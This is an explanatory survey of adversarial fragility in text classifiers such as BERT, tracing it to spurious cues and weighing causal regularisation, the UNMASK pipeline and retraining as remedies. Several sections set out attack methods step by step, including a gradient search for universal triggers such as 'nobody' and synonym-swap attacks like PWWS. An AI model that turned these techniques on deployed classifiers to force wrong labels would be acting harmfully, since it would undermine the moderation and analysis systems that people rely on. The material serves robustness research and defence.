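# Spurious correlations as a cause of adversarial fragility in language models, and causal regularisation as a remedy

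## Spurious correlations, small perturbations and causal graphs

A language model is a neural network that learns statistical regularities from large amounts of text. With some further training on labelled examples, it can classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, comments as abusive or harmless, and pairs of sentences as agreeing or contradictory. Such classifiers score well on texts that resemble their training data, but a swapped word or a typing error can reverse their answer. Some researchers attribute this fragility to spurious correlations, which are links between a feature of the text and the label that hold in the training data even though the feature does not determine the label. Some hope to train classifiers that are harder to fool by using tools from causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to distinguish causes from mere associations. Both the diagnosis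 and the remedy are still open to dispute.

### Text classifiers and their cues

A text classifier takes a text x and returns a probability for each possible label y. Write f_θ(x) for these probabilities, where θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers (BERT, a mid-sized model from Google, has about 110 million of them). Training searches for the θ that makes the average loss over N labelled texts as small as possible:

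θ* = arg min_θ (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The loss ℓ measures how badly a prediction fits the label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the right label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3. The formula does not take into account why a prediction is right, so any pattern that helps across the training set lowers the loss. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) remark in *Causal Machine Learning* that it would be wasteful for a model to ignore such patterns unless something in the training forced it to.

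Frees and Pollack (2025), in *CausalSent Interpretable Sentiment Classification with RieszNet*, used the IMDB dataset of 50,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative. Reviews that contain the word "love" are 18.4 percentage points more likely to be positive. But one negative review uses the word to describe a character, the girl the hero loves, and then calls the man an awful actor. A classifier that relies heavily on "love" will probably get that review wrong.

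A *cue* is a word, phrase or sentence pattern that a model can use to guess the label. A *spurious correlation* is a statistical link between an input feature and the label that does not come from the feature determining the label, and that can break when the data change. A *spurious cue* is a cue linked to the label in this way. "Love" is only partly spurious, because "I loved this film" does state a verdict. The spurious part is whatever share of the 18.4 points comes from the words it tends to appear with. Frees and Pollack estimate the word's own effect at 2.9 points.

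A correlation between a pattern and a label in the data is not enough to show that a classifier relies on the pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, built a pipeline to test for this reliance. A language model proposes surface patterns, and a statistical test keeps those that correlate with a label. A language model then rewrites texts to remove the pattern without changing the right answer, and the pipeline records how far the classifier's probability for the associated label drops. On MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the task is to say whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, BERT depended on nine of the ten patterns that passed the statistical test. RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained relative of BERT, depended on six. On IMDB, the pipeline could test eight word patterns, all strongly associated with a label, and BERT depended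 on none of them. The IMDB result comes from a single training run, and Ravuru and Srivastava expected it, because words of praise and blame are what the task is about.

### Small edits and how to score them

An *adversarial perturbation* is a small edit that is chosen to change the model's answer but should not change the correct answer. Given the sentence "The acting was dreadful", an attacker might misspell a word ("dredful"), swap it for a near-synonym ("awful") or insert something irrelevant ("We saw it on a Tuesday"). Word swaps have had the most attention. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) explain why in *S-GBT*: spelling correction can undo many misspellings, and paraphrases of whole sentences often alter the meaning, whereas a synonym usually preserves both grammar and meaning.

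The condition that the correct answer stay the same is harder to guarantee for text than for images. An attacker can change an image's pixels by amounts too small to see, but readers can see any change to a text, so the researcher has to argue that the change does not affect the correct answer. Sometimes it does. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) describes a check of several editing techniques in which a significant portion of the edited texts had lost their original label or human raters strongly disagreed about them. If an edit turns a complaint into praise, a classifier that changes its answer is correct, and counting the change as a successful attack inflates the attack's success rate.

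Attackers also differ in what they know. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) uses "white-box" for attacks in which the attacker has the network's full internals, including its gradients, which show how the output responds to each part of the input. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit texts and read the answers.

*Robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after a given attack. Bouri and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text word by word, and it classified 89.1% of IMDB test reviews correctly. They then attacked 1,000 of the correctly classified reviews with PWWS, which replaces influential words one at a time with synonyms from a dictionary. The network still classified only 0.2% of them correctly.

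Robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it. For AraBERT, an Arabic language model, *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* (2026) cites an accuracy loss of 7% under one method of choosing word substitutions and 37% under another that uses gradients. A robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit, since a better attack may make the model fail on more inputs.

Bouri and colleagues attack only texts that the model classified correctly beforehand, so their results don't account for lower accuracy on unedited text. Their new method, tested on a convolutional network, keeps 80.3% of its correct IMDB answers under PWWS, against 76.3% for the best earlier method. But its accuracy on unedited reviews is 79.4%, against 90.2%. Multiplying the two figures for each method gives the share of all reviews classified correctly under attack, which is about 64% for the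 new method and about 69% for the earlier one, so the ranking reverses.

*Certified accuracy* is the share of test inputs for which a proof or statistical guarantee shows that no edit in a stated set changes the correct answer. For word swaps the set usually consists of every version of the text that the attacker can build from a fixed list of substitutes for each word. If S(x) stands for all those versions, the certificate must establish that

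f(x′) = y for every x′ in S(x)

where f(x′) is now the label that the classifier picks. Checking them one by one is hopeless. A review in which twenty words have eight substitutes each has 9²⁰ versions, more than ten billion billion, so the guarantee has to come from mathematics that bounds the classifier's output over the whole set at once. For the same model, the same texts and the same set of edits, certified accuracy cannot exceed robust accuracy (apart from the small error rate that a statistical guarantee allows). Authors do not always keep the terms apart: the 90.7% that Bouri and colleagues announce as certified robust accuracy on a question-topic dataset is, in their own results, accuracy under one particular attack.

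Certificates do not cover edits outside the certified set. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), a study of models that rank search results or grade answers, found a similar limit in ordinary defences. In its experiments, defences tuned to word swaps did not reliably protect against inserted text, or the reverse. For defences without a certificate, the most informative test is an *adaptive attack*, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. For instance, a defence that only hides the gradients will look strong against any attack that needs them, but an attacker who knows the gradients are hidden can choose a method that works without them.

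### Failure under attack and failure under shift

A spurious cue can also cause a classifier to make errors without an attacker. *Distribution shift* is a difference between training and test data that no attacker has chosen, such as a cue no longer going with its label. For example, a classifier trained on reviews of romances may be used on reviews of war films, where "love" appears in different contexts.

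In symbols, ordinary testing measures the average loss over texts from the training distribution P. A test under shift measures the average over some other distribution Q. A test under attack goes back to P but replaces each text's loss with the worst loss that any permitted edit can produce:

- ordinary: E_P[ℓ(f(x), y)]
- shift: E_Q[ℓ(f(x), y)]
- attack: E_P[max over x′ in S(x) of ℓ(f(x′), y)]

These quantities can vary independently. A model may do well on every new collection of texts gathered so far, yet each text may have some rare combination of synonym substitutions that makes the model fail.

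A common measure for shift is *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the subgroup of test data, defined by label and cue, where the model does worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided the sentence pairs of MNLI into six groups, by the three labels and by whether the pair contained a negation such as "never" or "nothing". Negation is correlated with contradiction in that dataset, so few pairs contain a negation without contradicting each other; the smallest group had 1,521 of about 206,000 training examples. On unedited test sentences, BERT scored 82.5% on average and 65.7% in its worst group. Worst-group accuracy also depends on choosing the right groups, and the mix inside a group can still change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports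 a method for bird photographs whose worst-group accuracy fell by about 34.7% when the species within the minority group changed.

Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized but not Robust?*, noted that papers on shift report accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data, papers on attacks report accuracy with and without edits, and hardly any report all of these. They reported all of them. In one experiment they trained RoBERTa on SNLI, another collection of sentence pairs, and then trained it again on the 10% of SNLI that remained after an automatic filter removed the examples that are easy for simple models, on the theory that easy examples carry the spurious cues. Average accuracy on unfamiliar test sets rose from 61.7% to 65.8%, but accuracy on SNLI test pairs with edited words and characters fell from 79.7% to 64.3%. Whether the filter appeared to succeed or fail would therefore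 have depended on which kind of test a paper reported.

That contrast is too complicated for a single robustness score to capture. Filtering had already lowered accuracy on unedited SNLI pairs from 89.6% to 62.6%. The edits did not lower the filtered model's accuracy further, but they lowered the ordinary model's by about ten points. The filter had mostly damaged the model's basic competence at the task. An attack that searches for a successful edit needed slightly fewer queries to fool the filtered model, 51.1 on average instead of 53.6.

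### Causal graphs and the do-operator

Whether a feature determines a label or merely accompanies it is a causal question, and causal inference has a notation for it. A *causal graph* is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, each arrow running from a cause to its effect. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, offer a graph for film reviews. Professional reviewers use more jargon than amateurs, and they are harsher. So the type of reviewer, N, has an arrow to the text X and another to the label Y. The text has its own route to the label through its content:

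N → X, N → Y, X → Y

N is a *confounder*, a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlate even if neither causes the other. Here that correlation adds to any due to the text itself, so jargon will predict a bad review even if no reader would take jargon for a complaint.

The *do-operator* distinguishes setting a value from observing it. The *interventional distribution* p(y | do(x)) is the distribution the label y would have if x were set from outside. Kaddour and colleagues give the example of an espresso machine, where the reading x on the pressure gauge is a good guide to the pressure y in the boiler, so p(y | x) changes with x. If someone breaks the gauge and forces the needle to zero, the boiler pressure does not change, so p(y | do(x)) is the same whatever the needle shows. In the graph, setting X deletes every arrow that points into it. For film reviews, this removes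 N → X and with it the indirect path from text through reviewer to label.

*Back-door adjustment* is the formula that recovers p(y | do(x)) from observed data by averaging over the confounder's overall frequencies. It differs from the ordinary conditional probability in a single factor:

- observing: p(y | x) = Σₙ p(y | x, n) p(n | x)
- intervening: p(y | do(x)) = Σₙ p(y | x, n) p(n)

Take a review x full of technical vocabulary, and suppose that p(negative | x, professional) = 0.8 and p(negative | x, amateur) = 0.3. Professionals write 90% of such texts but only half of all reviews. Then

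p(negative | x) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.75

p(negative | do(x)) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55

The extra 0.20 in the observed figure arises because the vocabulary is evidence about who wrote the review. An attacker can fake that evidence. Suppose the attacker starts with a plain-worded version of the same review, that professionals write only 10% of such reviews, and that the jargon makes no other difference, so 0.8 and 0.3 stay the same. The observed probability for the plain version is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.35, and a classifier that fits the data well will call it positive. Adding the jargon raises the observed probability to 0.75 and changes the prediction to negative, while the adjusted probability stays at 0.55.

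Changing the jargon no longer changes the adjusted classifier's prediction, but that prediction can still be wrong. The classifier labels both versions of the review negative, so if the review is actually positive, it is wrong both times. It will also be less accurate on average on data like the training data, because it ignores a correlation that helps predict sentiment there.

The formula also requires the right graph and some knowledge of N, and film-review datasets seldom record who is a professional (Zhao and colleagues used random noise in place of the confounder). The arrow from text to label is a choice too. If the label is the star rating that the reviewer had in mind before writing, the reviewer's opinion causes both the text and the label, and rewriting the text afterwards does not change the rating. The arrow makes more sense if the label is the verdict a careful reader would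 draw from the words. Kaddour and colleagues warn that researchers often cannot test such assumptions from the data.

A related quantity describes single words. The *total effect* of a variable is the whole change in an outcome when one changes that variable by intervention, through every causal path. Put "supposedly" in front of "brilliant" and the review gains a sceptical word, but "brilliant" also stops being praise; the total effect counts both. If T is 1 when a word is present and 0 when it is absent, the average total effect on the label is

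E[Y | do(T = 1)] − E[Y | do(T = 0)]

Statisticians call this the average treatment effect, a term from medical trials. Estimating it for "love" requires comparing reviews whose other words are alike, because words like "romance" and "flowers" appear alongside "love" and are themselves linked to the rating.

Quantities like these can enter the training loss. A *causal regulariser* is a term added to the loss that pushes the model towards relations judged causal and away from those judged spurious:

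total loss = cross-entropy + λ × penalty

The penalty might be the squared gap between a word's effect on the model's output and the effect a causal estimate assigns to that word. The number λ sets how much accuracy on the training data the designer will give up for a smaller gap.

### Three claims and the argument that joins them

Work on spurious cues and adversarial attacks tends not to separate three claims. The first is that trained language models base their answers on spurious cues. The second is that this reliance is one reason small edits flip the answers. The third is that training with a causal objective makes the answers harder to flip by removing the reliance.

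Spurious correlations can make a classifier vulnerable to small perturbations. The right answer does not depend on a spurious cue, so an attacker can change the cue without changing the right answer. If the classifier depends on the cue, its answer may change. Removing that dependence removes one way to attack the classifier. Zhao and colleagues reason this way when they attribute adversarial vulnerability to confounders that an attacker can manipulate.

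Each step assumes something that an experiment could contradict. The first assumption is that the trained model relies on the cue, and the IMDB result in *UNMASK* shows that strong correlations in the data do not guarantee this. The second is that the attacker's permitted edits can change the cue. Synonym swaps can replace "love" with "adore", but they can do little to change the length of a review. The third is that changing the cue affects the prediction enough to change the label, which a cue worth two or three points will seldom do alone.

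The argument also treats spurious cues as the main weakness that attacks exploit, but there are others. A classifier that attends only to "dreadful", a legitimate sign of a bad review, may still fail on "dredful" because it does not recognise the word. That failure has nothing to do with spurious correlation, so a causal graph of reviewers will not fix it. Penalties that ignore causation can also reduce fragility. Those of Bouri and colleagues limit how sharply a network's output can respond to any change in its input, regardless of which words are causes, and they reduce the number of successful attacks. So if a causal penalty makes a classifier more robust, one still has to ask whether the causal part is responsible.

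Other evidence directly contradicts the argument. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) reports that training on attacked examples made models rely more on spurious features. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) find that it can increase or reduce this reliance, depending on how strong the spurious correlation is and how easy the genuine feature is to learn.

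## Words that give away the label in natural language inference

SNLI and MNLI are datasets for natural language inference. Each example pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the label is entailment (the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true), contradiction or neutral. Since the label depends on how the two sentences relate, the hypothesis alone should reveal very little about it. In both datasets it reveals a good deal, and researchers have used this flaw to test whether models rely on spurious cues and whether an attacker can exploit that reliance.

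### How the hypotheses came to carry clues

The makers of SNLI showed crowd workers a photo caption and asked for three hypotheses: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs in the hypotheses, without the premises. It chose the right label for 67.0% of SNLI test pairs, compared with a baseline of 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MNLI it reached about 53%, compared with a baseline of 35%.

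These patterns probably arose because the workers took shortcuts. The quickest way to write a true sentence is to make the caption vaguer, so "dog" becomes "animal" and an exact number becomes "at least". To write a sentence that might be true, a worker can add a purpose or a cause, because the photo seldom shows why people do things. For a false sentence, a worker can add "no" or "nobody", or write that someone is sleeping, which contradicts almost any caption about an activity. The instructions may have encouraged some of this. In their example, the premise describes two dogs running through a field, and the entailed hypothesis mentions animals outdoors. "Outdoors" and "animal" are among the five words most closely tied to entailment in SNLI.

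Better writers leave fewer clues. *IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian dataset, has one test set by lay writers and one by experts. The three most revealing words in the lay set were all negations, against one of the three in the expert set. Replacing the crowd with language models does not solve the problem: *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that "sitting" and "couch" give away the contradictions written by the model Mistral. Both words were in its prompt. (They are also in SNLI's sample contradiction, about pets on a couch.)

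Gururangan and colleagues then tested three neural networks that read both sentences. The best scored 93.4% on the SNLI pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right and 72.7% on the rest. The researchers concluded that such networks rely heavily on the clues. The gap fits that conclusion, but pairs without a clue may also be harder for other reasons. The score of 72.7% also means that the network was using the premise too, because the hypothesis alone misleads on those pairs. A firmer test has to change the clue and check whether the network's answer changes.

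### Pointwise mutual information

Such a test needs a list of clues, and the usual way to draw one up is *pointwise mutual information* (PMI). It compares how often a word w and a label c occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

PMI(w, c) = log [ p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c)) ] = log [ p(c | w) / p(c) ]

A PMI of zero means that the word carries no information about the label. Take "nobody". Verma and Agarwal (2024), in *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, calculated that 96% of its occurrences in SNLI are in contradictions, and contradictions make up about a third of the data. So, with natural logarithms,

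PMI(nobody, contradiction) ≈ log(0.96 / 0.333) ≈ 1.06

The maximum is log 3, or about 1.10, for a word that occurs in contradictions only.

A rare word can get the maximum PMI by chance, for example if it occurs only once, in a contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count. That word then has counts of 101, 100 and 100 for the three labels, and its PMI drops to 0.007. A word that occurs 1,000 times, 960 of them in contradictions, would still have a PMI of 0.89.

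None of the five words that rank highest for contradiction in SNLI appears in more than 3.2% of the contradictory hypotheses, so the 67% must come from many different clues. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) uses p(c | w) directly and calls the words with high values "give-aways". Neither score shows whether a trained network uses the words.

### A search for words that flip every answer

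Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, supplied the classic test. A *universal trigger* is a word or short string that pushes a model towards a chosen label when an attacker puts it in front of any input. If ỹ is the label the attacker wants and t; x is the text x with the trigger t in front, the aim is to find

t* = arg min_t E_x[ℓ(f(t; x), ỹ)]

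An attacker cannot nudge a word by a small amount the way one can nudge the brightness of a pixel. But a network represents each word as a vector, called an embedding, and the loss has a gradient with respect to that vector. The search for a one-word trigger uses this as follows:

1. Put "the" in front of every hypothesis in a batch, and compute the average gradient ∇ℓ of the loss at the embedding e of "the".
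2. For each word in the vocabulary, with embedding e′, estimate how much the loss would change if that word took the place of "the": (e′ − e)ᵀ∇ℓ.
3. Run the network on the 40 words with the most promising estimates and keep the one that really gives the lowest loss.
4. Repeat from that word with another batch.

The estimate in step 2 crudely assumes that the loss is linear, but it reduces a search through the whole vocabulary to 40 trials.

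Wallace and colleagues ran the search on two networks trained on SNLI. One of them, the decomposable attention model, compares the two sentences word by word. The search found the word "nobody". Adding it to the front of the hypothesis cut that model's accuracy on entailed pairs from 89.46% to 0.15%, and the model classified 99.43% of them as contradictions. The accuracy of a third network, not used in the search, fell from 90.88% to 0.50%.

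Most of the triggers had high PMI with the label they pushed the model towards. "Nobody" has the highest PMI of any word with contradiction, and all ten of the listed triggers towards contradiction were above the 97th percentile. The match was weaker for neutral and entailment. "Adoptive", a trigger towards neutral, was at the 27th percentile, and several triggers towards entailment also ranked low.

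Wallace and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, testing words with a high PMI for contradiction as triggers without any search. The decomposable attention model's accuracy on entailed pairs fell to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked". Someone could have chosen these words from the training data without access to the model.

To check how much damage any inserted word would do, Verma and Agarwal compared triggers with random words on ELECTRA-small, a compact relative of BERT. Triggers lowered its accuracy on entailed pairs from 90.2% to 25.8%, and random words lowered it to 71.2%, so about 19 points of the loss don't depend on the word being a clue to the label. Random words did much less damage on neutral pairs, where accuracy was 86.7% without an insertion, 84.0% with random words and 25.8% with triggers.

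### Why entailment is a hard target

Triggers rarely changed a prediction to entailment. On contradictory pairs, they lowered accuracy by an average of 8 to 19 points, depending on the model, and the new errors were neutral predictions. With "joyously" in front, the decomposable attention model labelled 29% of contradictions neutral and 0.03% entailment.

Wallace and colleagues suspect that the main cue for entailment is word overlap, where the hypothesis repeats words from the premise. A trigger has to be the same for every pair, and no single word can increase the overlap with every premise. Verma and Agarwal offer another explanation for why triggers work less well on contradictions. They argue that these hypotheses already contain many give-away words, and adding one word in front does not cancel them.

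A third reason for the asymmetry is logical. Adding content to a statement usually makes it a stronger claim, so an added word can easily stop a hypothesis from following from the premise but can rarely make it follow. Even a network that used no spurious cues would therefore show some of it. All three explanations can be true at once, and the trigger experiments do not distinguish between them.

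### Triggers without training data, and in contracts

An attacker may not need the training data. *MINIMAL* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021) started from strings such as "the the the", changed the words until a network predicted a given label with high confidence, and then searched for triggers on these artificial texts. For one SNLI network, the method again found "nobody", and accuracy on entailed pairs fell from 91% to below 0.6%. The method also worked when it generated only hypotheses, which suggests that the network had stored associations between single words and labels. The artificial SNLI texts included "naked" and "sleeping", which are at the very top of the PMI ranking, but the words in these texts averaged only about the 70th percentile, so the link with PMI was weaker than the examples suggest.

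Clues from the data explain less in other tasks. In *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection*, Xu, Broda and colleagues (2022) attacked a version of BERT that flags unfair clauses in online platforms' terms of service. An eight-token trigger found by gradient search reduced its detection of unfair clauses from 80.1% to 16.9%, while the eight words with the highest PMI for "fair" reduced it only to about 76%. Nine in ten clauses in this dataset are fair, and PMI tends to pick very rare words from it, so they also tried a variant that gives more weight to frequent words. This reduced detection to about 60%, roughly a third of the damage done by the gradient search. The remaining damage may come from clues that a word list cannot express, or from weaknesses unrelated to correlations in the training data.

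### Breaking the correlation by retraining

If the correlation between "nobody" and contradiction causes the fragility, breaking the correlation should remove it. Verma and Agarwal tested this by training ELECTRA-small for one more pass on 6,000 SNLI pairs. Half of the pairs had triggers in front, spread evenly over the three labels. On pairs with triggers, accuracy rose from 25.8% to 90.1% for entailment and from 25.8% to 87.5% for neutral. Accuracy on unedited pairs fell by less than two points for either label.

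This experiment is close to ideal, but its result has two possible explanations. The network may have stopped treating "nobody" as a sign of contradiction, or it may have learned to skip an ungrammatical first word, which would defeat the attack while the network still used the clue in ordinary sentences. Retraining with random words at the start of sentences would help distinguish the two.

They also did not search for new triggers against the retrained network. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) did so for a classifier of film reviews in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, alternating between attack and retraining for 100 rounds. Accuracy on the attacked reviews rose from 3.0% to 48.8%, a large gain but far from a full recovery. The two results are not directly comparable because the tasks differ, but it is easier to defend against only those triggers the network has already seen.

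### When the inserted word changes the right answer

All of these attacks assume that the inserted word doesn't change the correct label, which is doubtful for "no". Adding "no" before "dogs are running outside" makes the hypothesis contradict a premise about running dogs. Adding it before "a woman is buying food" produces nonsense, and a reader might ignore the added word. Wallace and colleagues kept the original label for both kinds of hypothesis.

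Other triggers add a claim that the premise does not support. Adding "championship" changed the predicted label to neutral for 98.4% of entailed pairs, which is a defensible answer if the premise mentions no championship. Arockiaraj and colleagues found that even "spaghetti", a word they picked by hand, cut accuracy on entailed SNLI pairs from 91.0% to 19.6%. A person who read "spaghetti" as part of the hypothesis would also hesitate to say that the hypothesis follows from the premise, which in SNLI is a photo caption.

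The objection is weaker for "nobody" when the rest of the sentence is intact. In Verma and Agarwal's example, a woman buys food from a street vendor, and the hypothesis begins "nobody a woman makes a purchase". A reader might find that garbled, but would be unlikely to call it a contradiction as confidently as the models did. Similarly, adding "tv" to a true sentence does not make it false. The best evidence for a spurious cue is therefore a word that changes the prediction to contradiction without negating anything. The published accuracies for "tv" and "naked" do not show how many predictions changed in this way. Human labels for the edited pairs would resolve much of this uncertainty.

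The problem is worse in sentiment analysis. When Arockiaraj and colleagues put "bad bad bad" in front of positive film reviews, accuracy fell from 91.0% to 37.8%. Their method for generating more natural phrases produced "irredeemably disgusting garbage", which lowered accuracy to about 4%. But these are ordinary opinion words, so the errors do not necessarily show that the classifier relies on a spurious cue. A review that opens by calling the film garbage and then praises it is at best mixed, and it may be reasonable to classify it as negative.

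Wallace and colleagues had anticipated this and used a word list to keep opinion words out of their sentiment triggers. The search then returned "zoning tapping fiennes", which lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. That string expresses no opinion, so the changed predictions are real errors, but Wallace and colleagues did not trace them to correlations in the reviews. A word list can miss some opinion words. Singla and colleagues used the same list, and their trigger against positive reviews was "useless endurance useless".

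### UNMASK removes the cue instead

Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK pipeline removes cues instead of inserting them. A language model proposes the cues, so they can include patterns that scoring individual words would miss.

In the first step, GPT-4o reads MNLI pairs in small batches, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns, such as "the two sentences share more than two words". It must write each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, compares the code with the pattern's description and sends faulty code back for repair. This process produced 625 proposals from 5,000 pairs, and 172 remained after repair and the removal of near-duplicates.

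Next, the pipeline runs every pattern on all 5,000 pairs, which it has split into two parts. On the first part, it tests whether the pattern occurs with a label more often than expected by chance, correcting for the large number of tests. It also requires an odds ratio of at least 1.5 (the odds of the label when the pattern is present, divided by the odds when it is absent). A pattern has to pass again on the second part, so one that passed the first time by coincidence is unlikely to be kept. The pipeline then ranks the patterns that passed both times and keeps ten.

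The steps so far do not use the model under test. A quick screening now checks whether the model over-predicts the associated label on pairs that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. Both BERT and RoBERTa did so for all ten patterns. But a model could over-predict contradiction in such pairs because of something else that tends to accompany the pattern, so the decisive step is to edit the text.

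GPT-4o rewrites the pair to remove the pattern while preserving the relation between the sentences. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without seeing the intended label. In one contradictory example, the premise states that Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal can take the form of a pagoda, and the hypothesis denies this with "neither", "nor" and "no one". The rewritten hypothesis still contradicts the premise, but it uses "cannot" and "unknown" instead of the listed negation words.

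For each pair j, the pipeline then records the shift in the model's probability for the associated label:

Δpⱼ = p(label | edited pair) − p(label | original pair)

It counts a cue as confirmed if the average shift is below −3 percentage points and a paired t-test gives a p-value under 0.01. The counts given earlier, nine of ten cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa, were the same in each of three training runs. Five of the ten illustrate the pattern:

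| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Average shift for BERT (points) | Confirmed for BERT | Confirmed for RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
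| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | No | No |

BERT and RoBERTa trained on the same pairs, so the same correlations were available to both. The difference between the last two columns must therefore come from the models. This is the clearest evidence here that the presence of a correlation in the data does not determine how much a model uses it.

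Ravuru and Srivastava also point to the bottom row, where the strongest of the ten correlations failed the test for both models. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the test had only 27 pairs. BERT's average shift was larger there than for some confirmed cues, but Ravuru and Srivastava estimate that the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size, so the cue's effect is best treated as unknown.

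The edits are a possible source of error. A human reviewer checked 50 of the accepted MNLI edits and judged that 45 had kept the right label. The other five had moved towards neutral, for example by changing "never" to "rarely". A good model should lower its probability for the old label on such pairs. A 90-point drop in one pair out of ten would alone produce an average shift of −9 points, as large as several of the confirmed effects. However, this was a strict count, and on a lenient reading all 50 edits kept the right label. RoBERTa's probabilities also barely changed on the same edits for three of the cues, and they should have changed more if label errors explained the result. The edits often remove several cues at once, so each shift is an upper limit on what one cue contributes.

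Removing the cues from IMDB reviews moved BERT's probability by only 0.67 points on average, and this null result also held for SST-2, a sentiment dataset of single sentences from film reviews. None of the five word patterns that the pipeline could test on SST-2 passed, and the average shift was 0.26 points. These results are compatible with the damage that "bad bad bad" does, because removing "terrible" from a scathing review leaves plenty of other evidence that the review is negative, while adding it to a favourable one supplies new evidence against the right answer. A model can therefore pass the removal test and still be easy to fool by insertion, so UNMASK's zero for sentiment does not rule out vulnerability to triggers.

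### From confirmed cues to HANS

HANS is a test set that targets word overlap, the cue that fixed triggers could not exploit. Its hypotheses reuse the words of the premise, but half of them do not follow from it. For example, "the lawyer saw the judge" does not entail "the judge saw the lawyer". After ordinary training on MNLI, BERT scored 52.4% on HANS, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. It labelled nearly every pair as entailment, and was right on 9.5% of the pairs where the hypothesis rearranges words from the premise and does not follow.

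Ravuru and Srivastava used the confirmed cues to retrain the models in several ways. The best method for HANS adds a small helper model that receives only the cues as input. During training, it multiplies the helper's probabilities with the main model's, so the main model gains little by learning what the cues already predict. The method also gives extra weight to pairs with a rare combination of cue and label. BERT's score on HANS rose by 12.58 points to 65.0%, with a loss of no more than 1.2 points on MNLI. RoBERTa started at 74.5% and gained 4.1 points.

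It is less clear how much of this gain depends on finding and confirming the right cues. With a simpler version of the helper method, the UNMASK cues brought BERT to 63.8%, and a list of ten high-PMI words brought it to 60.5%. The word list therefore produced most of the improvement, even though HANS tests overlap between two sentences, which single words cannot express. The comparison is rough, because the word list had only one training run and results on HANS vary widely between runs.

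Reducing a model's dependence on the cues did not always help, either. Another method retrains only the network's last layer on data in which cues and labels are balanced. It reduced the average shift in BERT's predictions after cue removal by 62%, but worst-group accuracy on MNLI, with groups defined by label and negation, fell from 62.1% to 37.9%. A smaller shift does not prove better reasoning, because a model that has become less confident in all its predictions will also shift less when a cue disappears.

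The same method worked well on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or harmless. UNMASK confirmed all ten of its cues there for both models, six of which were mentions of religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation. Retraining the last layer raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, about what earlier work achieved with hand-labelled groups.

HANS and CivilComments both measure performance under distribution shift. Neither involves an attacker who searches for an edit, and Ravuru and Srivastava did not try triggers such as "nobody" on the retrained models. Their closest test to such an attack is ANLI, a set of pairs that people wrote to fool language models. With the simpler helper method, BERT scored between 23% and 30% on ANLI's three parts, below the 33% expected from random guessing.

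## Synonym swaps and chance correlations of rare words

The give-away words in SNLI came from the habits of the people who wrote it, but spurious cues can also arise by chance, because a word that occurs only a few times may fall mostly under one label. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues, 2021) argues that these chance correlations help word-swap attacks succeed. For example, if "certainly" is neutral in the training data and "definitely" happens to occur more often in positive reviews, an attacker can replace "certainly" with "definitely" to push the classifier towards "positive" without changing what the review means.

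### How many words match a label by chance

Take a training set with equal amounts of positive and negative text, and suppose that 10,000 neutral words occur ten times each. Each occurrence is like a coin toss. There are ten ways for exactly nine of the ten to land in the positive class and one way for all ten to do so, so the probability of at least nine is

(10 + 1) / 2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0107

About 107 of the 10,000 words will therefore look strongly positive, and about as many will look strongly negative.

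Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each word, shows what such a word is worth to an attacker. The weight is the logarithm of the word's frequency in positive texts divided by its frequency in negative texts. Nine occurrences against one give log 9, or about 2.2. A genuine sign of a bad review that is three times as common in negative texts has a weight of about −1.1, so one lucky word cancels two genuine ones. (In practice, programmers usually soften the weights of rare words.)

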